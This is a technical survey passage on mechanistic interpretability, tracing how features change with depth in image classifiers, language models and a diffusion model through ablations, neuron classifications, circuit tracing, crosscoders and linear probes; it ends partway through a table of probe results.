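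Inspection can show that units or features in a layer respond reliably to particular things, and that the mix changes with depth. To learn whether the network uses them, researchers have to intervene. Bau and colleagues did this by removing some of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene network. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting these four to zero lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0% on the task of telling ski resorts from other scenes, where chance is 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5% but hardly changed accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 left accuracy for ski resorts at 77.7%. The network clearly relies on a few units with sensible labels to recognise a ski resort, but the experiment doesn't confirm those labels, since the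 "snow" unit would matter just as much if it detected only smooth white surfaces.

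## The stages proposed for language models

Researchers can study a single unit by finding the inputs that activate it most. This works fairly well in image networks but worked much less well in language models. Many neurons in a language model's MLPs respond to several unrelated things, and researchers at Anthropic had made almost no progress on the earliest MLP layers. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore changed the model instead of the method of studying it.

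"Softmax Linear Units" replaced the nonlinear function in each MLP with x · softmax(x), which makes large values suppress small ones. For example, it turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that occupies one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors features that have their own neurons. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each of several hundred neurons without knowing which kind of model it came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible single explanation for about 60% of the neurons, compared with about 35% in ordinary models of the same size.

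The new models let Elhage and colleagues describe neurons at different depths. Early neurons often respond to words that the tokenizer has split. One responds to "ing" when it follows "Trend", and there are similar neurons for "Libert" and "arian". Others respond to a token in only one context. For example, one neuron responds to "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans. Middle neurons respond to more abstract things, such as numbers that count people but not those that count anything else. Late neurons turn words back into tokens. One in the last layer responds to "st" and raises the probability that "rag" comes next, which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers".

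An image classifier has nothing like these late neurons because it interprets pixels without generating any. The network that draws kitchens only generates them. A language model interprets and generates text with a single stack of layers, so it makes sense that its most abstract features lie somewhere in the middle.

Elhage and colleagues called their account very preliminary. They chose the examples by hand from models with 16 to 64 layers and did not compare layers systematically. They later warned that the passages that activate a neuron most strongly reveal little about its weaker responses. The same problem arises when researchers inspect image networks.

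### Four stages and their signs

Lad and colleagues took the word "detokenization" from this work, divided the late part of the sequence into two stages and looked for measurable signs of each stage. They had found that removing a middle layer harms a model much less than removing the first or last one, which suggested that layers have different functions at different depths. The table summarises the other main signs.

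| Stage | Proposed function | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining neighbouring tokens into words and names | Strong attention to the nearest tokens; heads that join pieces of words |
| Feature engineering | Building features of meaning and context | Peak accuracy for a probe of word meaning; predictions still very uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into likely next tokens | More neurons that promote particular tokens, with a peak at about 85% of depth |
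| Residual sharpening | Suppressing features that blur the prediction | More neurons that suppress particular tokens; larger MLP outputs |

These signs are measured separately, using attention, linear probes, the logit lens and the output weights of neurons. They may not all change at the same depth, so the boundaries between stages depend partly on which sign one uses.

### Detokenization

Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each layer gives to the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and found that early layers focus on nearby tokens. They also made 16-token inputs in which the last four tokens form one word, such as "refurbishments" or "circumnavigate". In one version of Pythia, a head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of the word to the last piece, with the most attention going to the first piece. The head does not show this pattern when the last four tokens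 don't form a word. Researchers call such heads subjoiner heads.

Attention to nearby tokens alone does not show that a model is joining words, since nearby words also matter for grammar. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* separates a preference for nearby tokens from a preference for matching ones. It does so for the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2, using only the weights and never running the model. The vector that enters this layer is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. A head's score between the current position i and an earlier position j therefore splits into six terms. Without the rescaling, they are:

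score(i, j) = eᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ + b·eⱼ + b·pⱼ

Here W combines the head's query and key matrices, and b comes from constants that GPT-2 adds to its queries. The term eᵢWeⱼ depends only on the two tokens, so the researchers could compare any current token with all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For "iens", the two tokens that score highest in head 7 are "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The researchers also measured how well each head's scores pick out pairs that are common in real text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88. Head 1, which scores highest when the two tokens are identical, averaged 0.40.

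The terms pᵢWpⱼ and b·pⱼ both favour nearby positions, so head 7 attends most to nearby tokens that are likely to belong with the current one. The analysis shows where attention goes, but not what the model does with the information or what stops a head from joining tokens that are already whole words.

This result conflicts with one detail of the four-stage hypothesis. Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the token lookup that depends only on the current token. The layer's input does depend only on the current token, as does its MLP in Pythia, but the first attention layer of GPT-2 brings in information from neighbouring tokens.

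### A split word from layer to layer

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens after attention has collected the pieces of a word, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. One of its examples is "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Measurements on many other words show roughly at which layers each step happens for a word like this.

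Before the first layer, each of the three positions holds only the vector for its own piece. Only the position of "appiness" can represent the whole word, because the mask stops each position from using later pieces. At "un", the text might still continue as "unlikely" or "unfair".

In the first two or three layers, attention moves information about "un" and "h" to the last position. Kaplan and colleagues measured this step on 5,571 two-token words. Attention from the second token to the first peaked in layers 2 and 3, then fell by up to about 90%. Compared with these second tokens, whole-word tokens attended less to the preceding token in the early layers and more in later ones.

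From about layer 3 or 4, MLPs begin to add a vector for the whole word. The researchers split words that are normally one token, such as "eating", into pieces, such as "eat" and "ing". They then removed the MLP outputs that matched the original word, which came from only about 5% of layers. The share of words that could be recovered from the last position fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of outputs at random had little or no effect. In a similar test, the model had to name the capitals of countries whose names had been split in two. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when the researchers removed the matching outputs, but only to 74% when they removed outputs at random. The model evidently uses the reassembled word to answer the question.

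By layers 5 to 7, the vector at "appiness" may work in place of the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues took vectors from the last positions of split words and inserted them into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. With vectors from these layers, the model wrote out the original word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Success rates fell after layer 7, perhaps because the vector by then represented a prediction of the next token instead of the word just read.

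The joined vectors can also serve as new vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues adapted them to the model's input and output format and left its existing weights unchanged. With the new entries, the model predicted the next token in Wikipedia text with 51.9% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for the original model.

Some words take many more layers to reassemble. When the researchers split common words at random places, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", the recovery rate peaked at more than 80% around layer 15. For words with typing errors, it peaked at a similar depth but at only about 40%. The researchers recovered these words by comparing the last position's vector with the input vectors of known tokens, and this method may account for some of the gap between layer 15 and layers 5 to 7. But a classifier that distinguished real words from shuffled pieces was also most accurate in the middle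 of the model, at 89% in layer 13. It reached only 61% on the second-to-last piece, which suggests that it responded to complete words and not just to familiar sequences of tokens. Detokenization therefore seems to overlap with feature engineering for much of the first half of the model.

#### Neurons for tokens and phrases

MLPs in early layers contain many neurons that respond to particular tokens. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched the first half of the layers in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it activated on nearly every occurrence of one to five specific tokens and on almost nothing else. These tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "title" and "titles". The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. The search also found neurons that respond to sequences of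 two and three tokens.

More than 80% of the token detectors push the residual stream away from the token that activates them, often while promoting tokens that might come next. Early layers therefore both add and remove information about the current token, and they have some direct influence on the prediction. This is a reason to doubt that the four stages strictly follow one another.

In the largest model, each layer has detectors for at most 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover more than 10,000. Voita and colleagues call this behaviour ensemble-like. However, the layers mostly divide the vocabulary among themselves, whereas ensemble averaging combines repeated estimates of the same thing.

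Neurons with a single clear meaning may still be a minority in early layers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time on seven Pythia models. Early layers represented compounds such as "social security" through combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. This arrangement, called superposition, allows a layer to represent more features than it has neurons. Judging by the weights, it was much more common in the first quarter of the MLP layers than in the rest. In the middle layers, the researchers found single neurons that seemed to represent broader contexts, such as Python code.

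### Feature engineering

Those context neurons provide some independent support for the second stage. Lad and colleagues tested for this stage with pairs of sentences that contain the same word, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in another about a robbery. They used a linear probe to predict from the word's vectors whether it had the same meaning in both sentences. The probe's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle of the model and then fell.

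At the same time, the logit lens gave high-entropy predictions throughout the early and middle layers, meaning that they spread probability across many tokens. The middle layers therefore contain easily readable information about meaning that the output step cannot yet turn into a confident prediction.

The 2025 revision of the paper appears to contain an error here. It describes the KL divergence between intermediate and final predictions as low in the early and middle layers, but "low" should almost certainly read "high". In the plots and the description of the next stage, the divergence falls from around the middle of the model. A low value would also mean that the early layers already give nearly the final prediction, which is incompatible with their much higher entropy. Suppose an early layer spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and the final prediction has an entropy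 of 2, measured with natural logarithms. The divergence of the final prediction from the early one is then ln 50,257 − 2, or about 8.8, which is high.

The evidence for feature engineering is weaker than for detokenization. The probe cannot show that the model uses the information it detects, and the meanings of ambiguous words are only a small part of what a language model has to represent. The other sign of the stage, a lack of progress towards a prediction, would fit many kinds of computation.

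### Prediction and suppression neurons

Much of the evidence about the second half of the model comes from the output weights of MLP neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Multiplying this vector by the model's output matrix approximates the neuron's direct effect on each token's logit. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, classified neurons by how these effects are distributed across the vocabulary, and Lad and colleagues used the same method.

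It relies on two statistics:

skew = average of (x − μ)³ / σ³

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here x is the effect on one token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects over the vocabulary. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and high when a few tokens receive far more extreme effects than the rest. Skew is positive when the extreme effects are mostly increases and negative when they are mostly decreases.

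If a neuron raises ten logits by 1 in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, its effects have a kurtosis of about 98 and a skew of about 9.8, so it is a prediction neuron. A neuron that lowers the same ten logits by 1 has the same kurtosis but a skew of about −9.8, so it is a suppression neuron. A neuron that raises half of the logits by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 has a kurtosis of only 1 and a skew of 0. Gurnee and colleagues call neurons that divide the vocabulary this way partition neurons and identify them by the high variance of their effects.

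Researchers found clear examples of prediction, suppression and partition neurons in a 24-layer GPT-2. One prediction neuron raises the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are often years. One suppression neuron lowers the probability of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. One partition neuron raises the probability of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the probability of those that do not.

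The pattern across depth was nearly the same in five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. Prediction neurons became more common after about the middle of the network, and at the very end of the network the balance shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also found this pattern in five Pythia models, which use separate matrices to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, so GPT-2's use of one matrix for both probably doesn't explain it.

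Lad and colleagues extended the count to 16 models. Prediction neurons were most dense at about 85% of depth, and the intermediate predictions approached the final one fastest where these neurons were becoming more common. The numbers varied greatly between model families. In the best-performing models of Microsoft's Phi family, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2. The order of the stages therefore seems more consistent across models than the number of neurons involved in each.

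#### Do these neurons form an ensemble?

Suppression neurons often activate when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain. Many neurons would then push for or against the same group of tokens, each with some independent error, and together produce a more reliable estimate. This would be ensemble averaging, which explains the name of the third stage. But their argument relies on when the neurons activate and how the neurons' effects overlap, not on a measurement of whether the errors are independent.

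Lad and colleagues tested the idea by training probes to predict, from 24 tokens of context, whether the next token would end in "-ing". They trained the probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons in the largest GPT-2, first one at a time and then in groups. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model's own predictions. Probes on groups of neurons did better than those on single neurons and sometimes better than the model.

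This only weakly supports averaging, because a probe that can use several neurons will usually beat a probe that can use one, whether the neurons repeat the same estimate or contain different information. The comparison with the model is also uneven, because the probe was trained to answer one yes-or-no question, while the model has to distribute probability over its whole vocabulary.

The classification is also limited to a neuron's direct effect on the output. Early neurons can matter a great deal through their effect on later layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) describes an experiment that zeroed the outputs of neurons that recur across separately trained models. The results suggested that those in early layers were particularly important for the final prediction. The first half of a model may therefore contribute substantially to the prediction even though it has few prediction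 neurons.

### The last layers

In roughly the last tenth of the model, prediction neurons become less common, but the intermediate predictions continue to approach the final one, sometimes faster than before. Lad and colleagues therefore proposed a separate last stage, in which suppression neurons are most common and the MLPs add larger vectors to the residual stream than they do earlier.

Suppression makes a prediction more confident when neurons lower the logits of unlikely tokens, and less confident when they lower the logit of the leading token, which spreads probability over the other tokens. In most cases the prediction's entropy falls towards the end of the network, but in some Pythia models it rises in the final layers. The 2024 preprint interprets this rise as a correction of overconfident predictions.

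Gurnee and colleagues found a mechanism in GPT-2 that can adjust confidence without favouring any particular token. One neuron in the last layer has unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, because it adds a large component to the residual stream in a direction that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. The output step then rescales the whole vector, which shrinks the part that determines the logits. For example, if the two highest logits differ by 4, the leading token is about 55 times as likely as the next. Halving the logits reduces the difference to 2 and the ratio to about 7, but keeps the tokens in the same order.

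When the researchers fixed this neuron's activation at higher values, the entropy of the predictions rose. A neuron in the previous layer had the opposite effect. In some cases, though, higher activation of the first neuron lowered the entropy, so the full mechanism may be more complicated. Counts of prediction and suppression neurons do not capture this kind of adjustment.

"Sharpening" is a misleading name for the last stage, since the final layers can also make a prediction less sharp. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) renamed it "residual calibration" in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Calibration means matching a prediction's confidence to how often it is right, which can require raising or lowering that confidence. The evidence for the stage shows that confidence changes, but not that each change improves calibration.

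### How firm the stages are

The hypothesis changed in other ways between versions. The 2024 preprint counted prediction and suppression neurons in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, and the 2025 revision added Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models for a total of 16. The preprint listed heavy use of attention as a sign of feature engineering, but the revision moved it to detokenization. This change fits the early peak in attention between pieces of a word, but it also shows that the boundary between the first two stages is uncertain. The revision called the four stages a "framework", while the NeurIPS version calls them a "hypothesis" for interpreting what layers do.

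The 16 models range from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading language models. Some of the evidence about early layers also covers two larger models, the OPT model with 66 billion parameters and one of Elhage and colleagues' models with about 50 billion. It is less clear whether the later stages look the same in models of that size. Lad and colleagues also averaged most of their measurements over about a million tokens of text, which could hide differences between kinds of token. For example, a common word that is already a single token needs no joining, so the model might begin other processing at that position sooner.

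The stages are defined by function rather than content, so a closer comparison with image networks would require a list of what neurons respond to at each depth. Gurnee and colleagues made a partial list by looking for neurons that activate on the same inputs in separately trained copies of GPT-2. A neuron's closest match in another copy tended to be at a similar depth, which suggests that depth affects what neurons learn to detect.

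In one 24-layer model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had close enough matches to count as universal. Many of these fell into families. Neurons for particular tokens were mostly in the first two layers, and neurons for a token's position in the text were concentrated in the first three. Neurons for a property of the previous token, such as whether it contained a comma, were most common a few layers later. Others responded to topics or regions, such as places in Canada or Japan.

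This inventory covers only about 1% of the model's neurons, but it shows some shift with depth from single tokens to wider context, a little like the shift from edges to larger patterns in image networks. Neurons for grammatical properties, such as plurals and negation, were not concentrated at any depth, so the inventory does not support a simple sequence from words to grammar to meaning.

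## How later features are built from earlier ones

To show that a later feature is built from earlier ones, researchers have to trace the connections between them and then test whether those connections produce the later feature. Finding units for wheels in one layer and a unit for cars in the next is not enough, because the car unit might respond to shiny paint and make no use of the wheel units.

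In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced such connections in InceptionV1, the image classifier whose early units researchers sorted by hand. They use "circuit" to mean a group of features and the weights that connect them. The vision transformer circuits described earlier, such as the one for Granny Smith apples, left out the computations between layers.

### Cars, dogs and curves in InceptionV1

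One unit in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Three of its inputs are units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. A connection between two units in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights, one for each position in the filter, so the weights show where each part has to be. The car unit responds most when windows are at the top of the filter and wheels at the bottom.

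In a simplified example with invented weights, a window adds 1 to the car unit's input when it is at the top of the filter and subtracts 1 when it is at the bottom. A wheel does the reverse. An upright car with two windows and two wheels gives a total of 4. The same car upside down gives −4, which the nonlinear function turns into 0.

The car unit therefore depends on how the parts are arranged, at least within the area of one filter, whereas a BagNet just adds up local patches. However, the evidence comes from the weights, and Olah and colleagues do not report a test with rearranged cars.

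In the next layer, the car feature no longer has its own unit but is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. This is an example of the superposition already described for language models. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two do not appear together. Someone who looked only at single units could wrongly conclude that cars disappear from the network at this depth. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so each layer's units must carry whatever later layers need.

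A circuit for dog heads spans four layers. For three layers, separate groups of units detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other. Later units then respond to heads facing either way. The network could have used a simpler method, such as detecting eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues also found more direct routes, which link parts of a head to the later units and bypass the left and right groups.

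Researchers have studied the curve detectors much more closely. Each of these fifth-layer units responds to arcs at a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Their main inputs are simpler curve and line detectors in the fourth layer. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid, in which the positive values trace a curve. The later unit therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up along a larger arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. This probably helps explain why the fourth-layer detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while the fifth-layer detectors do not respond to them.

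Several tests support this account. Images that researchers generated to excite the units always contained curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one unit, that unit's response weakened and the unit for the next orientation responded instead. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit responded to them. By a conservative estimate, complete and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation across the dataset. This test included weak responses, which most inspection studies ignore.

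In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors by setting a network's weights by hand, using the main ideas they had found in the trained network. The handmade units responded approximately as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations, so this construction is sufficient to detect curves. The trained network may do more, since Olah and colleagues note many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

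The car and dog circuits have not been tested as rigorously. Olah and colleagues point out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, but they left that experiment on the dog circuit for later work. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but did not show that the same pattern of weights builds them in each network.

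### Tracing features in a language model

Reading circuits from the weights is harder in a language model, where many neurons have several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible relationships. Attention also makes the connections between positions depend on the input.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues avoided the first problem by replacing the neurons with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to calculate an MLP's output from its input, again using only a few active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

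aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ the activations of that layer's features, and ŷₗ the estimate of the MLP's output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero.

For each prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights fixed and add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and the sum of these effects determines whether the second feature becomes active. The researchers draw the features and effects as a graph and remove the least important parts. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%.

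These graphs describe a substitute for the model, which may not work the same way as the original. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder, without corrections, matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The method also doesn't show why the model attended to particular positions, only what information attention moved.

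### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas features and the capital-naming features activate features that promote "Austin".

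The researchers tested this account by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the capital-naming features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming features but left the Texas features largely the same.

In the most direct test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had identified from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the experiment is good evidence that the model can first identify the state and then use it to find the capital.

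However, the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut, and the swap does not measure how much each contributes to the normal answer. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated. Some of these routes skip nearly the whole network. In arithmetic problems, for example, first-layer features for the equals sign can directly promote simple numbers as the output.

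Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had already looked for hidden intermediate steps. They used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which requires a model to identify Stevie Wonder first. Lindsey and colleagues report that earlier research found two-step recall in some cases but not all. They also cite evidence that models can fail when they identify the intermediate answer only after the early layer that holds the knowledge needed for the second step. Such failures are a clear sign of composition, because they would not occur if the order of the layers did not matter.

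Overall, the graphs resemble the stages proposed for language models. Features for input tokens usually come first, more abstract features in the middle, and features that promote or suppress output tokens at the end. In the Dallas example, one late feature makes "Austin" less likely in contexts where it is the probable next token, much like the suppression neurons found in other models.

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation of the model's behavior on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

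### Features that span many layers

Once a layer adds a feature such as "Texas" to the residual stream, it stays there unless a later layer removes or changes it. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each layer will therefore find the same feature many times, so it is not obvious which layer the feature belongs to.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two features present in five successive layers. The MLPs in the third and fourth of these layers combine them into a new feature, which persists into the fifth. Separate autoencoders for each layer would find 13 features, counting the original two in all five layers and the new one in three. A description with three features and one combination would be much simpler.

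A crosscoder looks for such a description by reading and reconstructing all the layers together:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_L x_L + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗ f + cₗ

Here xₗ is the activation vector of layer l, x̂ₗ its reconstruction and f the list of feature activations. ReLU sets negative values to zero, E and D are learned matrices, and b and cₗ are learned constants. Each feature has one activation for the whole network but a separate output vector for each layer. That vector's length shows how strongly the layer represents the feature, and its direction shows how the layer encodes it.

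The researchers trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer language model. With the same total number of features, it performed substantially better than 18 separate autoencoders, so the layers must share a good deal of structure. Most features were strongest in one layer and weaker before and after it, often declining gradually, and many remained substantial in most or all layers. The researchers also limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. Performance changed fairly evenly as they widened the window from one layer to all 18, so there was no obvious natural span for a feature.

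The directions of features also drifted considerably between layers, even where the features remained strong, though less than chance would predict. The network therefore does more than carry an unchanged vector forward.

Another experiment compared the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. Some features appeared only before the MLP, some in both places and some only in the output. Those that appeared only in the output seem to be newly computed. One of them responded to words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for particular words of this kind. Features that appeared in both places often pointed in different directions before and after the MLP, so the MLP apparently passes on many features in a new form without computing anything new from them.

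A feature can therefore be assigned to a layer only approximately. Researchers can identify the layer where it is strongest or the layer that first computes it, but these may differ. When a feature grows gradually across layers, the cause is also unclear, because several layers may each compute part of it, or one layer may compute it and the next amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues call their results preliminary and warn that a simplified circuit may not match the steps the model takes.

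Features also persist in vision transformers, as the Granny Smith circuit showed. A circuit in either kind of model may therefore have far fewer steps than the network has layers.

### Text and images in one network

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it in each of several passes through the same network. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell], which turns a written prompt into an image in four passes. Its first 19 blocks process text and image patches in separate streams, which have separate weights and exchange information only through attention. The next 38 blocks process both together.

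Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for both streams and compared the features in three blocks, which they number from 0.

| Block | Text stream | Image stream |
|---|---|---|
| 6, early | Phrases such as "crochet teddy bear" and "taking a photograph" | Vertical and diagonal lines, grids, areas of red or white |
| 12, middle | Personal names and quantities; some features respond only to the token that ends the prompt | Bicycles, cat eyes, hands gripping objects, reflections, shadows |
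| 18, late | Mostly the token that ends the prompt; a few features for subjects such as food | Floors and tabletops, the right-hand outline of the main object, city scenes |

These blocks are early, middle and late only within the two-stream part. Block 18 is just a third of the way through the whole network. The researchers selected 256 of the 49,152 features in each transcoder for display, using a score that favoured strong and reasonably frequent responses, so the table's counts are not representative.

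The image stream shows the familiar progression from lines and colours to objects, although some of its later features describe the layout of a scene. The text stream loses most of its recognisable content with depth. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the image stream has already taken up this content through attention. They also compare the network to language models, whose features grow more abstract with depth, but the comparison is weak for the text stream because a separate language model processes the prompt before it enters the network, and the text stream does not have to predict a next word. Features at the same depth of one network can therefore develop very differently, depending on what each stream receives and what the network uses it for.

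A diffusion model has a sequence of passes as well as a sequence of layers. In block 6, colour features were most active in the first two passes, while features for lines and edges were most active in the last two. Text also had less influence in later passes. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two passes removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them in the last two never removed it.

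#### New features and near-copies

Some features in this network combine several earlier ones. For example, a feature for watercolour style in image block 11 draws on five features from blocks 6 to 10, including image features for steam and bright colours and text features for pastel shades and haze. Changing all five together made the style stronger or weaker but left the subject the same. The researchers present this as an illustration and did not include it in their blind evaluation.

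A feature for reflections in image block 12 comes mainly from a nearly identical feature in block 11, which has about ten times the influence of any other source. Suppressing the two features had different effects, however. Among images in which suppression removed or weakened the reflection, the water or other reflective surface stayed intact in 38 of 44 cases for the block 11 feature, but in only 18 of 48 for the block 12 feature. The later feature may therefore be a modified version of the earlier one that includes more of the surroundings.

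A larger experiment tested how text features contribute to colour. When asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one, and the graph traces this partly to text features that associate stop signs with red. Across eight prompts for objects in unusual colours, the unmodified model produced the requested colour in 36.2% of images. Suppressing a red feature in the image stream raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three text features chosen from the graph raised it to 82.1%.

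That result is weaker evidence for the traced connections than it appears. Choosing three text features only because they were often active together with the red feature gave 76.7%, which was not significantly different. Features chosen from the graph did spoil the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

Mazur and colleagues also removed individual features from the original network and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. On average, the earlier features in a graph accounted for 84% of the input to a text feature but only 46% of the input to an image feature. Much of how image features are built therefore remains unexplained.

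### What selected circuits leave open

The curve circuit is the strongest of these examples, because researchers both worked out from the weights how it is built and rebuilt it. The evidence for the car circuit shows which parts the unit combines and where, but doesn't include an equally direct test. The Dallas experiment confirms an intermediate step in a language model, though the model also uses a shortcut. The watercolour circuit is plausibly a case of composition, but its test was less formal. The reflection features show that a connection between layers may mostly preserve something already present.

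These circuits do not show what share of a network's depth goes into composition, because researchers chose circuits they could understand. Mazur and colleagues examined roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise relies on prompts for which the method worked. Composition may be common in the cases the methods cannot explain, or those cases may consist largely of small adjustments spread over many features.

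The number of steps in a circuit is also a poor measure of how many layers a network needs. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin includes at least two dependent operations, but each may take several layers, and other layers may only preserve or strengthen the result. Csordás and colleagues tested whether questions with more steps use more of the network and did not find deeper computation for harder questions.

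## What can be read out of each layer

Linear probes show less about any single computation than traced circuits do, but they let researchers compare every layer of a network.

### Classes, boundaries and distance in image networks

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio trained probes to name the class of a photograph from the activations at different depths of ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks. The probes were wrong for 99% of images at the input, 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. The error rate fell at nearly every block and never rose by more than one percentage point. Probes on another classifier, Inception v3, improved just as smoothly with depth.

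Part of this trend may come from the design of the probes. To keep them small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over all positions, leaving one number per channel. The probe at the input therefore received 3 numbers, and the last one received 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so the extra channels can't explain the whole trend.

Later layers make information about an image easier to extract, but they cannot add any, because each layer computes its output from what came before. In the notation of information theory, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The pixels of a photograph already determine whether it shows a lion, but no weighted sum of pixel values separates lions from everything else. In training, the information has to be easy to extract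 only at the last layer, which feeds a linear classifier, so the steady improvement across earlier layers is a by-product.

The probes' improvement across layers is consistent with both smooth refinement and composition, since a layer that assembles wheels from curves would also make cars easier to detect. The improvement can also occur without training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

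Alain and Bengio probed for the classes that the networks were trained to predict. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) probed a 12-block vision transformer, trained to classify images, for two properties absent from its training labels. One set of probes predicted whether each image patch contained part of a boundary that most human annotators had marked. The other predicted the average distance from the camera to the surfaces in each patch of photographs of indoor scenes.

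| Layer | 0 (input) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries: average precision (higher is better) | 0.456 | 0.817 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.803 | 0.617 |
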